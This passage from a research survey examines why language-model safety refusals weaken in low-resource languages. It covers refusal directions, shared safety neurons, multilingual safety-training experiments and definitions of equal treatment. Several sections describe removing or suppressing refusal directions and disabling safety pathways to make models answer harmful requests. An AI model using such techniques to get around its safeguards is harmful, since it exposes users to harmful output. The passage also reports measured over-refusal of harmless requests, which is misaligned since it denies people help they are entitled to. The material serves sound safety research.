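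Two numbers are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose that harmless English requests have an average state of $(1, 1)$ and harmful ones $(4, 5)$. The difference is $(3, 4)$, which has length 5. Dividing by 5 gives a direction of length 1, $(0.6, 0.8)$. A request's score is the *projection* of its state $(h_1, h_2)$ onto this direction, meaning how far along the direction the state lies:

$$s = 0.6h_1 + 0.8h_2$$

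Harmless requests score 1.4 on average and harmful ones 6.4. Suppose the model refuses any request that scores above 3.9, halfway between the two averages. Real models have no such exact cutoff, but raising the score generally makes them refuse more often. The table shows three ways in which Swahili requests could differ from English ones.

| Invented Swahili case | Harmless average | Harmful average | Harmless score | Harmful score |
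|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted | (0, 0.5) | (2, 2.5) | 0.4 | 3.2 |
| Blurred | (2, 2) | (2.2, 2.1) | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Rotated | (2, 1) | (−2, 4) | 2.0 | 2.0 |

In every row, the average score for harmful requests is below 3.9, so the model answers. In the shifted case, the score still separates harmful requests from harmless ones, and a threshold of 1.8 would work for Swahili, so the model is failing to act on a difference it still registers. In the blurred case, the model fails to recognize harmful requests, because the two averages nearly coincide and no threshold would sort the requests reliably. In the rotated case, harmful and harmless requests are as far apart as in English, but the difference is at right angles to the English direction. The English score therefore doesn't measure it, and refusals learned in English can't use it.

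### Does the English direction work in other languages?

Wang and colleagues machine-translated English requests into 13 other languages and tested open models from four families. When they suppressed the refusal direction they had found in English, refusals largely disappeared in the other languages too. Suppressing directions taken from German, Chinese or Thai had the same effect. Strengthening the English direction increased refusals. In Gemma-2-9B, the share of harmful requests the model answered fell to zero in most languages, and from 58% to 28% in Yoruba. The directions were roughly parallel across languages, which explains why a direction taken from one language works in others.

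Wang and colleagues limit their claim to "safety-aligned" languages, those in which a model already refuses reliably. Yoruba, the only clearly low-resource language in their set, falls outside that group. Before calculating each language's refusal direction, they also dropped the harmful requests that the model leaned towards answering. This helps to isolate refusal, but in Yoruba it leaves only the minority of requests that the model already tended to refuse, and these may resemble English requests more than typical Yoruba requests do.

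In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, Ivanova (2026) repeated the procedure with Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik on Qwen2.5-14B. The model answered 4.9% of harmful requests in English, 24.7% in Belarusian, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik. Strengthening the English direction cut the rate to 1% in Belarusian, but only to 41% in Bashkir and 43% in Tajik. The English direction therefore affects refusals even in languages where the model rarely refuses, though less reliably.

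Directions calculated from Bashkir and Tajik requests had much weaker effects. The Bashkir direction did almost nothing to refusals in English. Suppressing the Tajik direction, however, raised the share of harmful Belarusian requests that the model answered from about 25% to 72%, so that direction must carry some of the same signal. Ivanova's conclusion that neither direction reliably changes refusals in any language tested, including its own, is therefore a little too strong for Tajik.

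The comparison also depends on the layer. At the layer used in Ivanova's main analysis, the Bashkir and English directions were nearly at right angles. They aligned better in later layers, while the Tajik direction matched the English one best in earlier layers. Looking at only one layer could therefore make a signal seem absent when it is in another layer. Ivanova tested one model and, not being a native speaker of the three languages, checked the translations through Russian, Turkish and Farsi.

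Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, reach a more pessimistic conclusion about Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. Native speakers corrected machine translations of harmful questions and wrote a second version of each that suited the local culture. The main measure is the share of the English difference between harmful and harmless requests that survives in the other language, counted along the English direction:

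$$\text{retained} = \frac{r_{en} \cdot r_{\ell}}{r_{en} \cdot r_{en}} \times 100\%$$

Here $r_{en}$ and $r_{\ell}$ are the harmful average minus the harmless average in English and in language $\ell$, respectively. In the invented cases, the shifted language retains 56%, the blurred one 4% and the rotated one 0%.

The published figures cover twelve pairs of model and language, across Mistral, Llama and Qwen2.5. The literal translations retained less than 10% of the English difference in every pair except Swahili in Llama, where they retained 27%. In six pairs the figure was slightly negative. In most pairs, the other language's direction was also nearly at a right angle to the English one, so these results look more like the rotated case than the shifted one.

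The locally adapted questions gave similar results (28% for Swahili in Llama), so cultural wording is unlikely to be the main problem. Oppong and colleagues also found that the literal and adapted versions differed from harmless requests in almost the same direction, which they interpret as a sign that models encode the concepts. This evidence is weak because both calculations subtract the same harmless average and the two sets of questions are rewrites of each other. The directions would probably match even if the model represented only the topic and nothing about harm.

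A control language would make the low percentages easier to interpret. Oppong and colleagues argue that no suitable one exists for models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, but Arabic seems a reasonable candidate because Llama-3.1-8B answered only 6.1% of harmful Arabic requests in Wang and colleagues' test. Figures below 10% would look alarming if Arabic retained 70% of the English difference, but would mean much less if it retained 20%.

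### Harm that a model registers but doesn't refuse

Wang and colleagues attribute the remaining gap between languages to harmful and harmless requests being less distinct outside English. They measured this with the silhouette score, which compares each request's distance from its own group with its distance from the other group. A score near 1 means the groups are tight and far apart, and a score near 0 means they overlap. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B.

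| Language | Silhouette score | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.50 | 1.9% |
| Yoruba | 0.32 | 82.9% |
| Thai | 0.24 | 10.0% |
| Chinese | 0.23 | 11.9% |
| German | 0.22 | 3.5% |

Harmful and harmless requests form the clearest groups in English, and the harmful requests that models answered lay between the two. But outside English, the scores for this separation don't predict refusals well. German has the lowest score but almost as few failures as English, while Yoruba has the second-highest score and by far the most failures. Yoruba scored much lower in Ivanova's test, at 0.085, possibly because the test used a different model or layer.

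Aziz and colleagues tested whether models detect harm in low-resource languages at all. They extended Wang and colleagues' test set to 23 languages and ran it on three models. Ten of the languages are high-resource, meaning each makes up more than 1% of Common Crawl. Six are low-resource, meaning each makes up less than 0.1% (Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba).

| Model | Harmful requests refused, high-resource | Harmful requests refused, low-resource | Harmless requests refused, high-resource | Harmless requests refused, low-resource |
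|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.6% | 28.8% | 0.9% | 13.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.5% | 32.5% | 0.6% | 5.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 94.5% | 70.3% | 1.7% | 10.1% |

They scored every request along a single direction taken from all ten high-resource languages. They measured how well the score separated harmful from harmless requests using the AUC, the chance that a random harmful request scores higher than a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5. The AUC was above 0.85 for most languages, and even the lowest values were far above 0.5, including cases where the model refused fewer than a quarter of the harmful requests. Harmful requests in low-resource languages still scored lower on average than those in high-resource languages, which is the shifted case.

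These results don't contradict Wang and colleagues' silhouette scores, because two groups can overlap badly overall while one direction still separates them. Suppose that two harmless requests have the states $(0, -5)$ and $(0, 5)$ and two harmful ones have $(2, -5)$ and $(2, 5)$, where the second number tracks something irrelevant, such as length. The first number separates the two groups perfectly, so the AUC is 1. But each request lies 10 units from the other member of its own group and only about 6 on average from the other group, so the silhouette score is about −0.4.

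The best evidence for the shifted case comes from an intervention by Aziz and colleagues. They built a simple classifier from the high-resource languages and adjusted it with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in each low-resource language. They used its output to determine when to strengthen the direction in the model and when to remove it. Across the six languages, refusals of harmful requests rose from 43.9% to 67.2%, while refusals of harmless ones rose only from 9.9% to 12.7%. That few examples could hardly have taught the models what harm looks like in Amharic or Khmer, so the models must already have contained much of that information.

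After the intervention, Gemma and Qwen still answered some harmful requests, but for different reasons. In Gemma, the classifier had mistaken 94% of these requests for harmless. In Qwen, it had correctly flagged 68% of them, but the model answered anyway. Amharic was the extreme case, where the classifier flagged 83.6% of harmful requests but Qwen still answered more than half of all harmful requests despite the strengthened direction. Resetting a threshold would fix most of Gemma's remaining failures but not most of Qwen's.

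The case for recognition is weaker because the test is easy. The harmless requests are ordinary instructions and the harmful ones ask for things like malware or defamation, so a direction could separate them partly by topic or vocabulary. On IndoSafety, the Indonesian benchmark, Aziz and colleagues' classifiers did worst on privacy leaks, misleading information and overreliance on chatbots, where the wording is less obviously alarming. An AUC above 0.85 on the main test therefore doesn't show that a model could tell a harmless borderline request from a harmful one.

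Aziz and colleagues and Oppong and colleagues disagree about Amharic. In Llama, Oppong and colleagues found a retained share of −7.4%, meaning that harmful Amharic questions scored slightly lower on average than harmless ones. Aziz and colleagues found that harmful Amharic requests usually scored higher. The teams used different requests, layers and reference directions, and nobody has tested which of these produced the disagreement. Oppong and colleagues used better prompts, because native speakers corrected them, but they call their own results correlational. Aziz and colleagues have stronger evidence about the mechanism because they changed the models' states and measured the replies. Oppong and colleagues also warn that models split Amharic into so many fragments that the measurements may be distorted for reasons unrelated to safety.

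Both teams nevertheless suspect that models often detect harm but fail to act on it. Oppong and colleagues cite a harmful request that Mistral answered in coherent, grammatical Swahili, so it can't have complied because its Swahili was poor. *Minionese* (2026), a study of 18 languages in four resource tiers, suggests that models can fail either to detect harm or to refuse once they have detected it. In most cases, the models' internal states contained usable information about harm, but it was too weakly linked to refusal. In the lowest-resource tier, that information fell to nearly chance level. If this pattern holds more widely, the cause of a wrong answer would depend on how much of the language the model had seen in training.

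The size of the gap these theories try to explain is also uncertain. Wang and colleagues' figures imply that Gemma-2-9B refused about 43% of 572 harmful requests in Yoruba, while Aziz and colleagues report that it refused 67% of what appear to be the same requests. Wang and colleagues translated the replies into English and then used a filter to classify them. Aziz and colleagues had GPT-4o mini label the replies, and human reviewers found that it counted too many refusals.

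### Components that several languages share

Other researchers look for the particular parts of a model that produce refusals, rather than a direction that summarizes its whole state at one layer. *Who Transfers Safety?* (2026) identified neurons, single units within a layer, that contribute to safe behavior in both English and another language. Disabling them sharply increased harmful replies in the non-English languages.

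Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Who Bridges Safety?*, traced chains of such neurons, which they call safety pathways, from one layer to the next. They analyzed Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B in English and nine other languages, and reported what happened when they disabled pathways in Llama and Qwen. On translated AdvBench requests, disabling the pathways that a language shared with English raised Qwen's rate of harmful replies from 32.5% to 91.7%, while disabling an equal number of random pathways left it at 32.3%. Disabling the shared pathways raised Llama's rate from 31.4% to 52.7% on AdvBench and from 43.9% to 53.7% on MultiJail.

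The random comparison makes this good evidence that refusals in several languages depend on a small set of common parts. But Miao and colleagues selected the neurons by how much they contributed to writing refusals, so the result mainly concerns how the model responds to harm and doesn't show whether it recognizes harm in each language. They also counted a pathway as shared only if English used it, so their method couldn't find pathways that, say, Korean and Swahili share without English. The description of English as a bridge to other languages partly reflects that choice.

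In their tests on Qwen, disabling only the shared pathways raised the rate of harmful replies to AdvBench requests to 91.7%, while disabling all of a language's safety pathways, which include the shared ones, raised it only to 82.7%. This is odd, because disabling more pathways should do at least as much damage. Perhaps the larger change left some replies too garbled for the judge to count as harmful, though the published comparison isn't enough to tell.

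*When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) gives less reason to think that English safety features reach other languages. In Llama, Qwen and Gemma, languages shared few safety features in the early layers and many more in the middle ones. But in Llama and Gemma, the signals for safety were strongest in the late layers, where English overlapped least with the other languages. Features common to English and another language made up at most 3.3% of those found in either language in Llama, 4.2% in Gemma and 12.5% in Qwen. These findings are compatible with Miao and colleagues' results if a small overlap accounts for much of the safety behaviour, as they report. They are harder to reconcile with the idea that models refuse through the same mechanism in every language.

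Nearly all of this evidence comes from small open models, mostly with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The interventions show that certain directions and parts affect refusals in those models. The explanations for why refusals weaken in low-resource languages are mostly correlational, because they rest on lower scores or fewer shared parts in the languages where models refuse less. Large commercial models may work differently, though Zhang and colleagues inferred a single safety trait from such models' replies, which is consistent with a common refusal direction.

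### What each theory predicts for borderline requests

A small change in score matters much more for a borderline request than for a plainly harmful one. *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs* (2025) found that wrongly refused requests often lie near the boundary between the safe and unsafe regions of a model's internal states. Aziz and colleagues found that, after their intervention, the harmful requests that models still answered and the harmless ones they newly refused also tended to lie close to the classifier's boundary.

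If Swahili lowers every score by 1 in the invented model that refuses anything above 3.9, a plainly harmful request that scores 6.4 in English falls to 5.4, and the model still refuses it. A harmful borderline request falls from 4.4 to 3.4, so the model now wrongly answers it. The harmless question about killing a frozen process falls from 4.1 to 3.1, so the model now rightly answers it. Under this theory, Swahili speakers get less protection and less over-refusal. Every flip is from refusing to answering, so the flip rate equals the refusal gap.

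If the states are blurred, the model would refuse some harmless Swahili requests that it answers in English and answer some harmful ones that it refuses in English. These opposite flips can cancel out in the refusal gap. In the rotated case, a request's English score would not predict its Swahili verdict, so kappa would be close to 0 even if the model refused equally often in both languages. Researchers could therefore use the two flip counts, $b$ and $c$, to help distinguish these theories without examining the model's internals.

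The available refusal rates only partly fit the shifted case. A uniform downward shift should reduce refusals of harmless requests, but in Aziz and colleagues' data they rose from about 1% in high-resource languages to 9.9% in low-resource ones. Labelling errors may explain much of that rise. Human checkers found that GPT-4o mini had wrongly labelled 32 of 473 replies (6.8%) as refusals. Without Yoruba, the average refusal rate for harmless requests in low-resource languages was 6.5%.

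That explanation doesn't account for the extreme results in Yoruba itself. Qwen refused 43.5% of harmful Yoruba requests and 39.8% of harmless ones, so its verdict hardly depended on whether the request was harmful. Blurred internal states would produce this pattern, but Aziz and colleagues could still read harmfulness from Qwen's internal state in Yoruba. A model can apparently represent the difference between harmful and harmless requests internally and still refuse both at nearly the same rate.

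Wang and colleagues, Aziz and colleagues, and Ivanova all took their harmless requests from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions, so they didn't test these predictions on borderline requests, where the theories differ most. That test would need matched requests across languages, such as the frozen-computer question in English and Swahili, with a score and repeated verdicts for each version.

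## Experiments that change the language of safety-training data

Developers write most of their safety-training examples in English, and researchers often blame this for verdicts that differ between languages. Researchers can test this explanation by training the same model several times, changing the safety examples or their language each time, and comparing the verdicts.

### Llama 2 before and after safety training

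Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of this kind in *The Language Barrier*. They began with the pretrained version of Llama 2 7B, which had no safety training, and gave it harmful requests in five high-resource languages (English, Chinese, Spanish, Portuguese and French) and five low-resource ones (Hausa, Igbo, Kamba, Halh Mongolian and Urdu). GPT-4 labelled each reply as harmful, harmless or irrelevant. The harmful rate is the share of relevant replies that were harmful.

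They then fine-tuned the model on example replies to harmful requests, machine-translated into all ten languages. They trained that version further with a reward model, which learns from human preferences to score replies. They also tested Meta's own chat version of Llama 2.

| Version of Llama 2 7B | Harmful rate, high-resource | Harmful rate, low-resource |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | 77.4% | 80.4% |
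| Fine-tuned on translated examples | 57.4% | 70.6% |
| Trained further with a reward model | 66.0% | 78.0% |
| Meta's chat version | 35.6% | 57.0% |

Before safety training, the two groups of languages were only 3 points apart. Every kind of training widened the gap, to between 12 and 21 points, because it helped the high-resource languages much more. (The paper prints gains for those languages that are 3 points larger than these rates imply, apparently because it subtracted from 80.4% instead of 77.4%.)

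This is weaker support for the usual explanation than it first appears, because the fine-tuned version's verdicts were uneven even though its safety data had the same translated examples in every language. Fine-tuning on a single low-resource language didn't help the low-resource group, while fine-tuning on a high-resource language helped only the high-resource group.

Shen and colleagues therefore suspect that the problem starts in general training, where the model sees too little text in the smaller languages. To test this, they gave the same safety fine-tuning to ALMA, a version of Llama 2 with extra general training on multilingual text. ALMA's harmful rate in the low-resource languages was 68.2%, against 70.6% for ordinary Llama 2, and they take this as support. But ALMA's rate in the high-resource languages was also 2.4 points lower, at 55.0%, so the gap between the two groups of languages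 was 13.2 points for both models.

The balanced data may also have been uneven in quality, because a small translation model produced the non-English examples and its Kamba was presumably worse than its Spanish. The reward model picked the better of two replies 63.3% of the time in high-resource languages and 49.4% in low-resource ones, which is about chance. It could therefore give the main model very little useful training signal in languages such as Hausa or Urdu.

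The nearly equal rates at the start also cover only a minority of replies, since the raw model's replies were relevant just 33.0% of the time in high-resource languages and 24.8% in low-resource ones. Meta's training raised relevance to 90.8% in high-resource languages but only to 36.8% in low-resource ones. A model that misunderstands most Igbo requests probably can't learn much from Igbo safety examples.

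### English safety data in Qwen3-8B

A newer experiment in *Who Pays More for Safety?* isolates the effect of English safety data. The researchers fine-tuned the raw Qwen3-8B twice, both times on the same 60,000 ordinary examples, split evenly among six languages. They added 20,000 more ordinary examples to one run and 20,000 English safety examples to the other.

The researchers compared the versions on harmless requests that sound alarming. A judge model read both replies and chose the more helpful one. The *safety cost* is roughly how often it preferred the version without safety data, so 50% means the safety data made no difference to helpfulness. The researchers also calculated the safety cost for the released Qwen3-32B by comparing it with a copy that lacks the refusal direction.

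| Language | Safety cost, two versions of Qwen3-8B | Safety cost, released Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| English | 57.9% | 57.4% |
| Chinese | 41.5% | 55.6% |
| Vietnamese | 43.8% | 47.0% |
| Arabic | 41.4% | 44.1% |
| Thai | 39.5% | 45.0% |
| Average outside English | 41.6% | 47.9% |

In the 8B pair, the safety data made replies less helpful only in English. The loss was 14 to 18 points larger in English than in the other four languages, which were close together. If the examples had taught a general caution that the model applied in any language, the loss would have been similar in all five, so this is good evidence that English safety data act mainly in English. The researchers left out Korean because the small versions wrote degenerate Korean.

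The figures outside English are below 50%, though, so the judge preferred the version with safety data about 58% of the time. That version was trained on fewer examples in those languages, so one would expect it to do worse there. Perhaps the safety examples were better written than the ordinary ones and taught the model to give fuller replies in every language. If so, the English result combines a gain from better examples with a loss from caution, and the loss from caution alone is larger than the 57.9% figure indicates.

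The two versions also differ in language coverage, because the 20,000 ordinary examples covered all the languages and the safety examples were only in English. A version trained on the same safety examples in Thai would show whether the penalty depends on the language of the data. Results from the released Qwen3-32B hint that it does, since its penalty is almost as high in Chinese as in English. The researchers attribute this to heavy use of Chinese in its safety training, but that is an informed guess because the developer hasn't published the training recipe.

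Other model families show the opposite pattern. In the same study, the safety cost averaged 19.3 points higher outside English for Gemma-3 and 10.9 points for Qwen2.5. Safety training protected users of these models about equally well in every language tested, so its effects evidently extended beyond English. It may have taught the models to refuse harmful requests in Thai or Arabic but taught them less well when not to refuse.

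### Training on twelve European languages

In *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026) varied the mix of languages in the training data. They built RefusEU, a dataset with more than 4,000 harmful requests in each of 12 European languages. Each request comes with a refusal and a harmful reply. They trained with *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which makes the preferred reply, here always the refusal, more likely relative to the rejected one.

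The experiment started from copies of Llama 3.1 with the refusal direction removed, so that any refusals after training would come mostly from the new data. Before training, the copies gave harmful replies to 59% (8B) and 68% (70B) of the test requests. The table shows the rates after training with four mixes of languages. The "smaller" languages are Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian. The paper calls them low-resource, though Polish and Czech have far more digital text than Somali or Yoruba.

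| Training data | Examples | 8B, six larger languages | 8B, six smaller languages | 70B, six larger languages | 70B, six smaller languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English only | 2,889 | 1.8% | 3.3% | 1.2% | 9.1% |
| Six larger languages | 17,334 | 2.6% | 3.9% | 0.6% | 5.2% |
| All except English | 31,779 | 1.4% | 2.9% | 1.2% | 2.9% |
| All twelve | 34,668 | 1.1% | 6.0% | 0.2% | 0.8% |

The 70B results fit the usual explanation. After English-only training, the model still gave harmful replies to 19.8% of requests in Slovenian and 13.5% in Slovak. Training on all twelve languages cut both rates below 2%, but the mixes with more languages also had more examples, so some of the improvement may come from more data.

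For the 8B model, English-only training left a lower average rate of harmful replies than training on all twelve languages (2.5% against 3.5%), with a twelfth of the examples. This contradicts Krasnodębska and colleagues' statement that the balanced mix was best for both models. The English-only version even did better in the smaller languages than Meta's released 8B model, which gave harmful replies to 18.5% of requests in those languages.

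A side effect of the English-only training may explain this. The share of the 8B model's replies in the user's own language dropped by nearly 40% for German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian, while the 70B model almost always replied in the right language. The small model may have reached its low rate of harmful replies partly by switching to English, where it had learned to refuse, while the large model stayed in Slovenian and sometimes complied. A Slovak speaker who gets a refusal in English is protected, but gets worse service than an English speaker.

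The paper also trained the 8B model on one language at a time.

| Training language | Harmful replies in English | Harmful replies in the training language | Harmful replies in Latvian |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.9% | 0.9% | 6.2% |
| French | 1.1% | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| Slovenian | 18.2% | 1.6% | 18.9% |
| Lithuanian | 26.6% | 5.0% | 13.8% |
| Latvian | 35.0% | 8.1% | 8.1% |

Safety training in a language generally worked well in that language, but transfer between languages was lopsided. English examples protected Latvian speakers far better than Latvian examples protected English speakers. Krasnodębska and colleagues find that transfer works best between related languages, such as Polish and Czech. Latvian and Lithuanian, both Baltic languages, are an exception, since French examples protected Latvian speakers better than Lithuanian examples did.

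The main limitation is that these tests contain no borderline requests. The models kept nearly all their general knowledge, but quiz questions on subjects like history don't test whether a model refuses harmless requests that sound alarming. When Neuwinger and colleagues tested a released RefusEU model on MultiJail, it gave harmful replies to 0.0% of requests on average in the nine languages other than English. RefusEU covers only one of those nine, Italian. The result in Thai, Bengali and Javanese could mean that the safety training transferred extremely well, or that the model refuses almost anything that sounds sensitive.

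### Training on both errors in 44 languages

Neuwinger and colleagues trained models to avoid both errors. To build their dataset, MSafeTemp, they took harmful English requests, replaced the harmful words with blanks, translated the rest, and filled the blanks with harmful or harmless terms. Each harmful request therefore has harmless counterparts in the same language. They trained on 44 languages and tested on 60, including 16 that were not in the training data.

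Training had two stages, fine-tuning and DPO. About 10% of the fine-tuning data taught the model to refuse harmful requests, 16% taught it to answer harmless ones, and the rest was ordinary instruction data. The DPO stage used pairs of replies that the model had written. For Apertus-8B, an open Swiss model, 91% of these pairs concerned harmless requests and taught it to prefer a helpful answer to a needless refusal.

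The table shows rates before and after both stages. The averages for harmless requests outside English combine the rates Neuwinger and colleagues publish for each language.

| Model and error | English | 43 other trained languages | 16 held-out languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B, harmful requests answered | 5.5% → 0.9% | 10.2% → 1.1% | 11.0% → 2.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, harmful requests answered | 9.9% → 0.2% | 16.0% → 2.0% | 16.0% → 2.1% |
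| Olmo-3-7B, harmful requests answered | 1.3% → 0.3% | 24.3% → 2.8% | 15.1% → 3.3% |
| Apertus-8B, harmless requests refused | 20.8% → 6.2% | 11.4% → 6.5% | 6.9% → 5.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, harmless requests refused | 6.4% → 5.8% | 4.6% → 4.8% | 4.0% → 6.8% |
| Olmo-3-7B, harmless requests refused | 10.3% → 10.1% | 2.6% → 22.1% | 2.3% → 14.1% |

Under-refusal fell sharply, by nearly as much in the held-out languages as in the trained ones. Some held-out languages have close relatives in the training set. Bosnian, for example, is closely related to Croatian and Serbian. But Basque has no living relatives, and Apertus's rate of harmful answers in Basque fell from 13.7% to 1.7%. Zulu is related to Swahili, which was in the training set, but the rate in Zulu fell only from 12.4% to 9.7%. Hausa also improved less than most.

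The results for harmless requests depend on the model. Apertus had refused far too many harmless requests in English and now refuses about 6% of them in every group. Llama's over-refusal hardly changed in the trained languages but rose in the held-out ones, so speakers of those languages got more protection but also more refusals of harmless requests. Olmo had almost never refused harmless requests outside English, but now refuses more than a fifth of them in the trained languages. In Swahili, its harmful answers fell from 20.3% to 1.0%, and its refusals of harmless requests rose from 0.3% to 45.1%. Its over-refusal in English stayed at 10%, so a developer who checked only English would have seen a safer model and missed the rise in over-refusal in other languages.

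Some of this over-refusal may not be real. Safety experts who speak the languages agreed with only 65% of MSafeTemp's harmless labels, often because a softened request still sounded harmful to them. Neuwinger and colleagues also found that most of the new refusals after the fine-tuning stage were partial or hedged answers, not flat refusals. Some language-level rates rest on fewer than 30 replies, so the Swahili figure is best read alongside similar figures for Estonian (43.6%) and Hungarian (38.9%).

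Training may also have made Llama refuse too many harmless requests. On OR-Bench, Cui and colleagues' English set of harmless requests, its refusals rose from 4.6% to 24.8%, although they fell slightly on MSafeTemp's own harmless English requests. Llama may have learned to recognize MSafeTemp's kind of harmless request without learning the general distinction. The judge classified about 20% of OR-Bench's requests as harmful, but that doesn't explain why the refusal rate rose fivefold. Training also lowered Llama's score on school maths problems from 84.0% to 68.5%, which Neuwinger and colleagues think may be due to the quality of the ordinary data in the mix.

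### Why there are few safety data outside English

The cheapest way to get Swahili safety data is to have a language model translate English data, but a well-trained model often refuses to translate a harmful request. It may also refuse to paraphrase the request or adapt it to another culture. MSafeTemp replaces the harmful words with blanks, which makes the request harmless, so the model will usually translate it.

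Preference training also needs examples of harmful replies, which a safe model won't write. Krasnodębska and colleagues got theirs from a copy of Llama 3.1 70B with its refusal direction removed. They generated more than 100,000 requests per language, but automatic filters discarded most of the material, leaving a little over 4,000 usable pairs in each.

People could write better data, but this is slow and expensive. Writing attacks in Yoruba requires someone who speaks Yoruba, understands AI safety and is willing to read disturbing text for days. Such people are hard to find, even for checking finished data. Neuwinger and colleagues had safety experts review data in 11 of their 60 languages, with one or two people for each.

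The shortage of non-English safety data persists because researchers build new datasets from existing ones. Krasnodębska and colleagues cite a review by Röttger and colleagues (2025) in which 113 of 144 safety datasets were only in English. MSafeTemp also started from English requests, and each translation keeps the harm label of its English original. Neuwinger and colleagues warn that a local name, such as that of an extremist group, can make a request more serious than its label suggests.

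### Training for the same verdict in every language

Some methods, such as MPO (Zhao and colleagues, 2025), use a model's behavior in English to train it in other languages. Miao and colleagues describe these methods as aligning each other language separately with one anchor language. They add that each language still needs many good replies and its own training, so the approach is hard to extend to dozens of languages.

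A simple version of the idea adds a penalty to ordinary training. If the model refuses a request with probability $p$ in English and $q$ in Swahili, the penalty is

$$\lambda\,(p-q)^2,$$

where $\lambda$ controls how much agreement counts. Apart from $\lambda$, this is the quantity that remains when one subtracts the noise floor from the flip rate. Training therefore reduces flips directly. Methods such as MPO work with scores for good and bad replies instead of refusal rates, but they too pull the other language towards English.

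Suppose a model refuses a harmful request 95% of the time in English and 40% in Swahili. With English fixed as the anchor, the model can reduce the penalty only by refusing more often in Swahili, which is what a developer would want. But if it wrongly refuses the question about the frozen computer 30% of the time in English and 5% in Swahili, the same penalty pushes the Swahili rate towards 30%. If the English rate can also move, the two rates will tend to meet in between, making wrong refusals less common in English and more common in Swahili.

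Training a model to match its English verdicts is a good goal only where those verdicts are right, and they are wrong often enough to matter. It would have brought GPT-5.2's English refusals into Swahili and taught the Grok models to answer harmful requests in Bengali more often.

The published comparisons can't show whether this happens in practice, because they count only harmful replies. Miao and colleagues trained Gemma-2-9B with several methods and tested it in English, Chinese, Korean, Bengali and Swahili. On MultiJail, the share of harmful replies fell from 12.3% to 11.5% with DPO and to 7.4% with MPO. Their method, which also uses English as an anchor but updates less than 1% of the model's parameters, lowered it to 2.3%.

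Neuwinger and colleagues tested a released MPO version of Llama-3.1-8B and found no benefit. Outside English, it gave harmful replies to an average of 3.9% of MultiJail prompts, compared with 3.3% for the original model, and the English rate stayed at 1.6%. The original model's gap between English and other languages was already small, so MPO had little to correct. But Miao and colleagues, using a different judge and fewer languages, measured a rate of 34.9% on MultiJail for the same original model, about ten times as high. The two sets of results are hard to reconcile, and they probably reflect differences between the judges more than the effect of MPO.

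This kind of training rewards agreement between languages, so a lower flip rate afterward would not be evidence of better verdicts either. A developer who uses it needs to measure both kinds of error in English first, because other languages will tend to inherit them.

### How much of the gap the data explain

Safety data can close most of the gap between languages on harmful requests in small open models. After MSafeTemp training, the difference between English and the 43 other trained languages shrank from 23.0 to 2.5 points in Olmo, from 6.1 to 1.8 in Llama and from 4.7 to 0.2 in Apertus. The size of the reduction depends partly on the scale, because English rates near zero leave little room for a gap in points. Llama answered harmful requests 1.6 times as often in the other languages as in English before training, and about 10 times as often afterwards. In relative terms, English improved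 most in Llama, although it was only one of 44 languages in the safety data, while the other languages improved more in Apertus and Olmo.

Adding safety data can close a gap between languages even if missing data didn't cause it. Aziz and colleagues raised refusals in low-resource languages without any retraining, so their models must already have had much of the information they needed. More safety data may strengthen the weak link between detecting harm and refusing, whatever made that link weak.

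The Llama 2 results suggest that safety examples do little when a model can't follow most requests in a language, and the gains in Zulu and Hausa may be weaker for the same reason. Safety data alone are unlikely to fix this, and the ALMA test suggests that a modest amount of extra general text won't either.

The safety data explain over-refusal less well. English-only safety data made Qwen3-8B less helpful mainly in English, as the usual explanation predicts. But when Llama and Olmo each trained on a 400,000-example sample of the MSafeTemp mix, Llama refused about 5% of harmless requests in the trained languages and Olmo 22%. The amount of data can't explain that difference, so what a model learned earlier matters a great deal.

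None of these experiments varies the language of the safety data while holding the number of examples fixed and measuring both errors, answering harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. Krasnodębska and colleagues changed the languages but tested only harmful requests. Neuwinger and colleagues measured both errors but compared each model with an earlier version of itself, not with one trained on the same number of English examples. Combining the two designs would be fairly easy, since both datasets are public. It would show whether an extra thousand Swahili examples improve safety for Swahili speakers more than an extra thousand English ones, and how many more of their harmless questions the model would then refuse.

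## What equal treatment of speakers would require

Before developers can train a model to treat speakers of different languages equally, they have to decide what "equally" means. It could mean that the model gives the same verdict on the same request in every language, or that it refuses requests at the same rate. It could also mean that the model is equally likely to refuse harmless requests and equally likely to comply with harmful ones, that it is equally helpful after safety training, or that it provides a minimum level of protection and help in every language. A model can meet some of these standards and fail others, and some ways of meeting a standard leave people worse off.

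In an invented example, a tester gives a model 50 harmful and 50 harmless requests in English, and the same 100 requests in a second language. The first two rows of the table show the results. The other three describe changes that would make the results in the two languages more alike.

| Invented example | Harmful requests refused (of 50) | Harmless requests refused (of 50) | All refusals (of 100) | Wrong verdicts (of 100) |
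|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 45 | 5 | 50 | 10 |
| Second language | 30 | 10 | 40 | 30 |
| Second language, refusing 10 more harmless requests | 30 | 20 | 50 | 40 |
| Second language, copying every English verdict | 45 | 5 | 50 | 10 |
| English, made as bad as the second language | 30 | 10 | 40 | 30 |

### Equal refusal rates

The model refuses 50% of the requests in English and 40% in the second language, a refusal gap of 10 points. The developer could close the gap by making the model refuse ten more harmless requests in the second language, but this would leave its speakers worse off. The model would then refuse 20 of their 50 harmless requests, compared with 5 in English, and would still answer 20 harmful ones, compared with 5 in English.

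Equal refusal rates can also be the wrong target in everyday use, because people may send more harmful requests in one language than in another. If a share $\pi$ of the requests is harmful, and the model refuses a share $H$ of the harmful requests and a share $O$ of the harmless ones, its overall refusal rate is

$$R = \pi H + (1-\pi)\,O.$$

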